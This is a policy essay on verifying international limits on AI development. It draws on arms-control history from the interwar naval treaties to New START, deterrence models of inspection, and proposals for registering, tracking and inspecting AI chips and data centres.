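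Recruitment gives weaker clues. Job advertisements show which skills a laboratory wants, and a group of specialists who stop publishing may have moved to secret work. These signs can suggest where to look, but they do not measure capability, and a company can hire people for a project that fails.

Leaks can reveal plans before there is anything to photograph. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is planning a site of roughly one gigawatt that may begin operating in late 2027 or early 2028. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Leaked claims need checking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared remarks attributed to DeepSeek's founder with technical papers and supply-chain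 data to judge whether the remarks were plausible.

Spies and intercepted messages could fill the largest gaps in what a state knows about a rival's AI. An employee or a stolen email might reveal an unreleased model's test results, a new training method, or the leadership's plans for either. How often this happens is secret. A source inside one laboratory may know nothing about another, and a rival that suspects it is being watched can plant false information.

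AI Frontiers expects China to have the advantage in spying, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on surveillance. This is one commentator's judgment, with no evidence from actual operations. Spying also carries a risk that satellite photography doesn't. A spy who can report on a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods or model weights, and the rival can't tell which the spy was sent to do.

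### How fast the same chips become more useful

A chip count goes out of date even if the rival never buys another chip, because of algorithmic progress. Recent estimates of how fast it cuts the compute needed vary enormously:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, says the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a factor of about 9 a year among the most efficient models, with estimates from 3 to 40.
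- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The error bars of the studies it reviews run from 1.1 to 300.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest models to reach each level of capability and finds that the compute required halves every two months.

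The estimates vary partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and partly because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models over longer periods. Some methods also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI's author accepts that, in one of his own papers, this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

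For a state watching Horinger, uncertainty about efficiency gains matters more than the fans. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 50 in a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run at the site a year later would be equivalent to between 2.4 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at today's efficiency. The gap between the low and high estimates would grow from a factor of 12 to a factor of almost 300, even if the site added no chips.

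The largest gains from better algorithms may be available only to developers with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If later improvements follow this pattern, a rival without large data centres will benefit less from them, and counting chips will remain informative. However, the experiments were tiny by modern standards, and the results for large models are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude.

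The same uncertainty affects forecasts of a breakout. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether an intelligence explosion could happen with no extra chips or human researchers. It happened in 49% of simulations, which may be too high because the model leaves out possible bottlenecks in the compute needed for training and experiments. The outcome depended most on the rate of efficiency progress, which satellites can't measure. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but it happened in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

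### Small sites, hidden sites and unclear uses

A rival could avoid detection by dividing its compute among many small sites. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have more capacity than Horinger, but each would use only about 1 MW and look like an ordinary commercial building. *How to Catch a GPU* calculates that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size. Training one large model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Harack and colleagues assume the loss of efficiency will be small, but they chose this pessimistic assumption to test their proposals, so it isn't evidence that a state could do it today.

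A state could also try to conceal a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that running 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea would be technically feasible but extremely difficult, because the chips need so much hands-on maintenance. Mines would be easier to work in, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still, since deliveries and commuting staff attract no attention there. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to achieve but can't be ruled out.

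Even when a site is in plain view, outsiders may not know who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW data centre whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. The operator says the campus handles requests related to training, but that doesn't reveal how its compute is split between training and serving customers. Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site is also marked as speculative, so the problem isn't limited to closed societies. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, so even someone who could see the chips at work might struggle to tell which was happening.

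### Errors in judging a rival's strength

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American models. Financial markets fell sharply. According to a Cipher Brief report quoted in AI Frontiers, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised. The report concluded from this that US intelligence had given no proper warning, although officials' public surprise is weak evidence of what the agencies knew. DeepSeek had published a paper on the model underlying R1 the month before, so part of the failure was that foreigners paid too little attention to it.

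More recent assessments of China depend on what the analyst measures. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge China to be "at parity" with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but well behind in chips and cloud computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Analysts would probably underestimate China's models if they had only the satellite images, and overestimate its compute if they had only the models. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were more cautious about catching up than many outside accounts were.

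Estimates of American data center capacity also vary, despite the many permits and company announcements. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected an Amazon campus in Indiana to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked the same campus fourth.

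In the 1950s, the United States overestimated Soviet forces and feared first a bomber gap and then a missile gap. Analysts could not see the forces, so they estimated what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that the factories were producing it, much as someone might now estimate Huawei's output from its supply of wafers. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer long-range bombers than estimated. By 1961, satellites had also found far fewer missiles than estimated.

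Better images corrected those errors because bombers stand on airfields and the missiles of the time needed large launch sites. Such images could correct a similar overestimate of China's data centres today. They would have helped much less with DeepSeek, where the error was an underestimate and the surprise was how the company trained its model.

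## When have rivals agreed to limit arms, and why so rarely?

The satellites that disproved the missile gap later helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit their missiles. Such agreements are rare, even though arming is expensive. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and two rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money.

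Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because of a transparency-security trade-off. A state that keeps its word can prove it by letting its rival inspect, but the rival would also see much else, which could make the state less secure. They think fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because inspections could relieve that fear.

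### How much a rival has to see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain over something they both want. One of them, the arming state, can secretly invest in new weapons. The other, the monitor, tries to find out. Each period runs as follows:

1. The monitor either makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or an invasion, which ends the bargaining.
2. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer.
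3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in weapons.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out, and the newly armed state can demand better offers from then on. If it fails, the monitor may or may not detect the attempt, and the state can try again.

Without a deal, the state invests, and the monitor either puts up with it or pays for a response. A deal saves these costs, and the monitor can use the saving to reward restraint. The arming state keeps its word if

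*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλG*

where

- *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period
- *λ* is the chance that one period of secret investment succeeds
- *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects an investment
- *S* is the surplus, the total saving from the deal
- *k* is the cost of one period of investment
- *G* is what the state gains from being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished.

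The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. That chance includes *λ* because successful cheating also exposes the cheater.

Suppose *δ* is 0.95, *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 0.1, *S* is 2 and *G* is 10. The right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.85. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71*τ. A state gains nothing by cheating if *τ* is at least 0.66 ÷ 1.71, which is about 0.39. At that value of *τ*, a state that kept trying to arm would have about a 78% chance of being caught before it succeeded.

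If satellites and spies already have at least a 0.39 probability of detecting cheating in each period, the two states can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the arming state lets the monitor see more.

But inspectors who can see whether a factory makes banned weapons may also learn how to destroy it. If they learn enough, the monitoring state will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, which limits how much monitoring is safe. No offer can satisfy both states if the value the monitoring state could expect from attacking with its new knowledge, plus the value the arming state could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming, is more than peace is worth to the two states together.

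With a monitoring ceiling of 0.3, the left side of the condition reaches only 0.70, which is less than 0.85, so the state would cheat and no deal is possible. With a ceiling of 0.6, any level of monitoring between 0.39 and 0.6 makes a deal possible. The table shows how the result changes when cheating is quicker or more rewarding. It keeps the other values fixed, although in practice inspections could change them too.

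| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a period | Gain from arming | Detection needed per period | Deal if safety caps monitoring at 0.3? | Deal if the cap is 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.39 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.66 | No | No |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.93 | No | No |

Coe and Vaynman also find that if openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how slowly the monitor responded. Detection could then be perfect, so a cheater would get only what it would have had without a deal, and the monitor would lose nothing by trying one.

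### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They chose them for their variety, so the tests can show that the trade-off matters in very different circumstances, but not how often it decides the outcome.

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors were supposed to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq was strongly tempted to cheat, because it had come close to a nuclear weapon before the war and still had the scientists. American intelligence was a poor substitute for inspections. It had missed the extent of the nuclear programme before the war, and Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

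That left intrusive inspections, which Saddam had good reason to fear. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that hid the weapons programmes also controlled his bodyguards. The United States was helping his opponents at home try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at palaces or at the security office's sites.

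Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof that it was hiding weapons, but the United States found none after invading in 2003.

The best evidence for this account is captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They were talking in private, so they had little reason to pretend. But the inspections were so dangerous largely because the United States wanted Saddam gone. The same information would have threatened him much less if held by a government willing to leave him in power.

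### Warships but not aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but such a small excess hardly mattered.

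The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Allied inspectors had already supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both the British and the French thought this had worked, so inspections were feasible.

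Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Its navy minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Another possible explanation is that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone, as Jervis's work on the security dilemma might suggest. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the conference records. Delegates couldn't agree on which weapons were offensive, and each government tended to describe the ones it relied on most as defensive.

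The naval treaties restrained spending on large warships for over a decade. Coe and Vaynman attribute their collapse in the mid-1930s to political changes in Germany and Japan. Monitoring had made the limits possible, but it couldn't keep them in place once governments no longer wanted them.

### SALT I and the INF Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections too, because inspectors might learn details of American warheads.

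Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification. The satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited silos and submarines. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites made the agreement possible and also determined what it covered.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) give more credit to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so even a clear photograph didn't show whether a rocket was a missile or a space launcher. By the end of the decade, it was putting missiles in hardened silos and launching spacecraft from large, well-known centres.

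The balance of forces had also changed between the two negotiations. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse regardless of what inspectors would be allowed to see. With only two negotiations to compare, it's hard to tell which of the three explanations mattered most.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Their launchers were small and could move at night, so satellites alone couldn't verify the ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States called for inspections anywhere and at any time. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could visit any American site, including factories that worked on stealth aircraft. Some called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it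 would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The CIA recommended against any inspections.

The negotiators settled on much narrower access. Each side would permanently monitor the gates of one missile factory on the other's territory. The Soviet factory made both the SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, so inspectors used an X-ray scanner to tell them apart. The scanner measured a missile's second stage inside its canister and revealed little else about the SS-25.

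Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. When the Politburo discussed inspections of Soviet forces in Europe in 1986, the head of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals but barely affect the balance of power.

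The treaty eliminated the missiles, and the inspections ended after the period both sides had agreed on. Russia later deployed a banned missile, and President Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in his first term.

Public statements about inspections are weak evidence for any of this. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would never have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. Private documents are stronger evidence, but far fewer are available from the Soviet side than from the American side.

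### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features decide how much this hinders arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and a deal needs more monitoring when this is difficult. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors are likely to learn more about other things when the technology is widely used. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, poor distinguishability raises the level of detection a deal needs, and high integration reduces how much monitoring a state can safely allow.

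Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, tanks, combat aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspectors' access |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, biotechnology: almost no agreements |

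They call the bottom right corner the dead zone, and their main example is anti-satellite weapons. American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit these weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle wasn't a weapon, but they couldn't find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures needed for inspections could pose an unacceptable risk.

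Civilian and military nuclear material are just as hard to tell apart, but an inspector in an enrichment plant learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, it worried that the Soviet Union would steal its nuclear technology, but it raised no wider military concerns. It also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

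The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the exception in the dead zone. It banned the weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. Even after the programme became known, the United States turned down the chance to inspect Russian laboratories in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence research, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

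This is what Vaynman and Volpe's model would predict for a promise with too little monitoring. They also count the convention as support for their theory, because its verification was so poor. That's reasonable, but the theory is harder to refute if both a missing agreement and a bad one count as support. The dead zone also contains only five cases, and two of them, drones and cyber weapons, are recent enough that governments may not have reached an agreement yet.

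### What the theories imply for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable problems. Signs that a system is for military use will usually be hidden in its software, so a rival would need access to its inner workings. Because AI is spreading through many weapons and commercial products, that access would reveal far too much. Uranium enrichment is a poor comparison because an enrichment plant is isolated from the rest of a country's military and economy, while a data centre may hold a company's best model weights, its training methods, its customers' data and perhaps some work for the armed forces.

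But the conclusion goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does. Governments have made no agreements to limit those technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that there was often little to gain from limiting them.

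The difficulty of telling military from civilian use also matters less if an agreement limits both. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and checked compliance without inspections, but they would have had to give up cars and lorries. A limit on every training run above a certain size would work the same way, and states would give up whatever civilian benefits the larger models might have brought.

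Under the deterrence condition, the amount of detection such a limit would need rises with the gain from cheating, *G*, and the chance of quick success, *λ*. *G* is large if a breakout brings a lasting advantage, and *λ* may also be high, particularly for a state that already has the chips and the staff. In the earlier table, doubling *λ* alone raised the detection needed from 0.39 to 0.93.

Satellites can detect a new gigawatt site with near certainty, but they could not easily detect a single oversized training run at an existing site such as Horinger. If intelligence detected only 10% or 20% of such runs, a deal would need inspections unless the temptation to cheat were small.

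A higher limit can reduce the temptation. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. By the same reasoning, a generous ceiling on training runs would be easier to monitor than a ban. But a state that trains models right up to the ceiling is closer to exceeding it, which raises *λ* again.

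Another option is to follow SALT I and set limits on things rivals can already see. For AI, that would probably mean data centres, their power supply or the number of chips. But SALT I didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides went on to add more. Algorithmic progress would weaken a limit on chips in a similar way.

False alarms are also a problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor never accuses a state that has complied. They expect a modest error rate to make little difference, but the more often a state faces punishment for cheating it didn't do, the less it gains by complying. Monitors of AI would probably raise many false alarms, because training a model is hard to distinguish from running one for customers.

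The trade-off may not be equally severe for the two main rivals. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm in a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites and much of the information is already public. This suggests the United States could open its data centres to inspectors more easily than China could. But if American laboratories have better methods, an inspector could steal more from them.

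A neutral inspectorate could in theory avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether each side complies, but the infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq is a reason for caution. An AI-chip equivalent of the factory-gate scanner would also help, if engineers could build one that both sides trusted.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead, such as attacks on particular targets, because a state can observe the effects without looking inside the system. But the state finds out about a violation only after the damage is done.

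### Do agreements fail because rivals want different things?

Some critics think rivals' conflicting aims would prevent agreement even if monitoring were possible. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), a former US defence official argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to overturn it and are building up their forces to do so. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's observation that arms control works best when it is needed least: the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain, but does not need one.

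Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to verify it. In Weisiger's view, neither side now sees much harm in going without one, because nothing has recently frightened them as the Cuban missile crisis did. Each also hopes to trade its consent for concessions elsewhere, for instance over Ukraine, and worries that seeming eager would weaken its bargaining position.

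The end of New START fits this account well. The treaty took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Russia stopped on-site inspections and data exchanges in 2023, but Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits.

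New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits, but President Trump called it a bad deal, complained of gross violations and asked for a new treaty. His administration wants the new treaty to include China. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that China won't negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the US and Russia.

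Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. When that period ended, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no dialogue was under way. In late September, the Kremlin was still waiting for negotiations to begin, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

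By both governments' accounts, the limits held for almost three years without inspections and lapsed when one government no longer wanted them. Losing inspections may have made Trump's complaint harder to refute, but the dispute over China would have remained even with inspections.

Trachtenberg's stronger claim, that opposed aims make meaningful agreements impossible, doesn't fit the Cold War. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, another agreement on long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons made no progress. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty and again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. The two governments were equally hostile in both sets of talks, so hostility can't explain why only the missile talks succeeded. The theories of Coe and Vaynman and of Vaynman and Volpe can explain the difference.

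Trachtenberg would answer that such agreements did the United States little good, because the Soviet Union cheated and used them to gain an advantage. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, agrees that Moscow's record is poor. For example, it built a radar that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, though it later corrected the violation. But he adds that the United States abandoned that treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran while the other side was complying. He also notes that the American and Soviet stockpiles have fallen from about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 each. How much of that decline is due to treaties rather than the end of the Cold War is debatable.

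Perkovich replies to Gray that working on restraint can itself improve relations between rivals. The INF Treaty is an ambiguous example, because Soviet policy had begun to change before the two sides signed it.

Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes opposed aims, since the two states bargain over something they both want. The monitoring state gets the other to limit its arms by offering it better terms in that dispute. Weisiger and Perkovich describe leaders for whom such offers are too politically risky, because opponents at home would attack any concession to a rival. An agreement on AI could fail for the same reason even if its monitoring were effective and safe.

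## Could inspectors find and count the chips?

Most proposals for monitoring an AI agreement begin with chips. Chips are easier to track than ideas, and Harack and colleagues point out that every developer needs chips.

Chips also come from very few factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could therefore watch most of the world's new supply at a few sites.

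Large groups of chips are hard to hide because of the power they need. One H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as the average American home. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the total power use of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

Large training runs need large groups of chips. Suppose 1,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) they complete a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip would need about 79 years to complete the same run.

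### What the proposals have in common

*How to Catch a GPU*, the July 2026 study of how small a data centre satellites can detect, also compares eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement. It starts from the principle that any chips capable of breaking the agreement must be under control, and divides the task into three problems:

- preventing escape, so that nobody uses monitored chips for banned training
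- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that new chips don't go to unmonitored sites
- detecting hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared.

Seven of the eight proposals would send inspectors to data centres, and seven would keep a register of where chips are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, credits the remaining proposal with a register too. All eight include ways to prevent escape, but two list no measures for detecting hidden capacity. According to the study, this detection will probably be the first part to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks.

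The proposals differ much more over how large a training run to allow. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²⁵ in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The other four proposals are mainly about verification and don't specify a limit.

### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Their draft, published in November 2025, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. These are its main limits, which they describe as best guesses:

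| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Training without approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Up to 10²² FLOP |
| Keeping chips outside monitored sites | Up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

The ban would rule out models that already exist. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. A 90-day run at Huawei's Horinger site could be about 370 times larger than the ban allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms will get more out of each operation. They also limited further training because the weights of many older models are public and no government can recall them.

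The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their owner could do small training runs without telling anyone, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

Existing rules rely much more on trust. The European Union imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

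### Declaring and registering existing chips

Under the draft agreement, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, bring it into a monitored site and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. States would update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state couldn't remove chips from the register just by declaring them broken.

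Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The draft's timetable is inconsistent. It allows 120 days for everything, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. Under the appendix, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. This schedule seems more realistic. Most chips are in a few very large sites, so the count would cover most of the world's compute long before it covered most of the clusters.

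Once a chip is on the register, inspectors could check its location remotely. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and considers software versions feasible in the near term. But current chips would need an update, which their owners could refuse, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the chips' security would withstand a determined government. Location checks also can't find chips that don't respond, though they can show that a registered chip is missing.

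### Following new chips from the factory

The draft would have monitors follow new AI chips through every stage, from the making of processors and memory to testing, packaging, assembly and installation at a registered site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rules for chip-making machines would be stricter, since both the United States and China would have to approve each sale. Chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

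Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty as an ordinary member. The draft suggests following a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

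### Inspecting sites and searching for undeclared chips

Inspectors would monitor registered clusters continuously, though the draft allows less foreign access at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Checking what the chips compute is a separate problem from counting them.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites. The host state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and until then they could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. An inspection could settle most suspicions about a large site, because racks of servers and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside.

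The procedure Scher and colleagues propose would allow at most 20 challenge inspections of each state a year, enough to follow up good leads but not to search thousands of ordinary-looking buildings. The whole Executive Council would also have to consent to each inspection. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. A veto would look suspicious but would not show what was in the building. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the passage they quote gives every member the right to request an inspection of any other.

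To choose where to send inspectors, states would combine several sources. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each would be for checking another country's declarations:

| Source | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | Little use | Little use |
| Power consumption | Very useful | Little use | Little use | Little use |
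| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are based on judgment rather than tests. The rating for power may be too generous, because an owner can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, as *How to Catch a GPU* notes. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. Scher and colleagues suggest checks such as visiting every aluminium smelter to confirm that nobody has turned it into a data centre.

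For smaller sites, inspectors would have to rely mainly on documents and people, and a government may be able to falsify documents and intimidate people. The draft tries to protect informants by offering them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues expect many to come forward, since states would probably sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread. Iraq's biological weapons programme shows that one well-placed defector can reveal what inspectors have missed, though this can take years.

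A register also shows a rival where a state's chips are. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because chips in known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. For the state that owns the chips, this is the transparency-security trade-off again, because a rival could use the register as a list of targets. The added risk is small for the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and greater for small or military ones. As a precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their long-range weapons under START I.

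### How many chips a small error would hide

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. A register that missed 1% of the total sold would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and one that missed 5% would leave a million.

The next table uses the same assumptions as the 1,000-chip example and also assumes that all the missing chips are used together in one training run.

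| Share missed | Unseen chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 1% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 145 days |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

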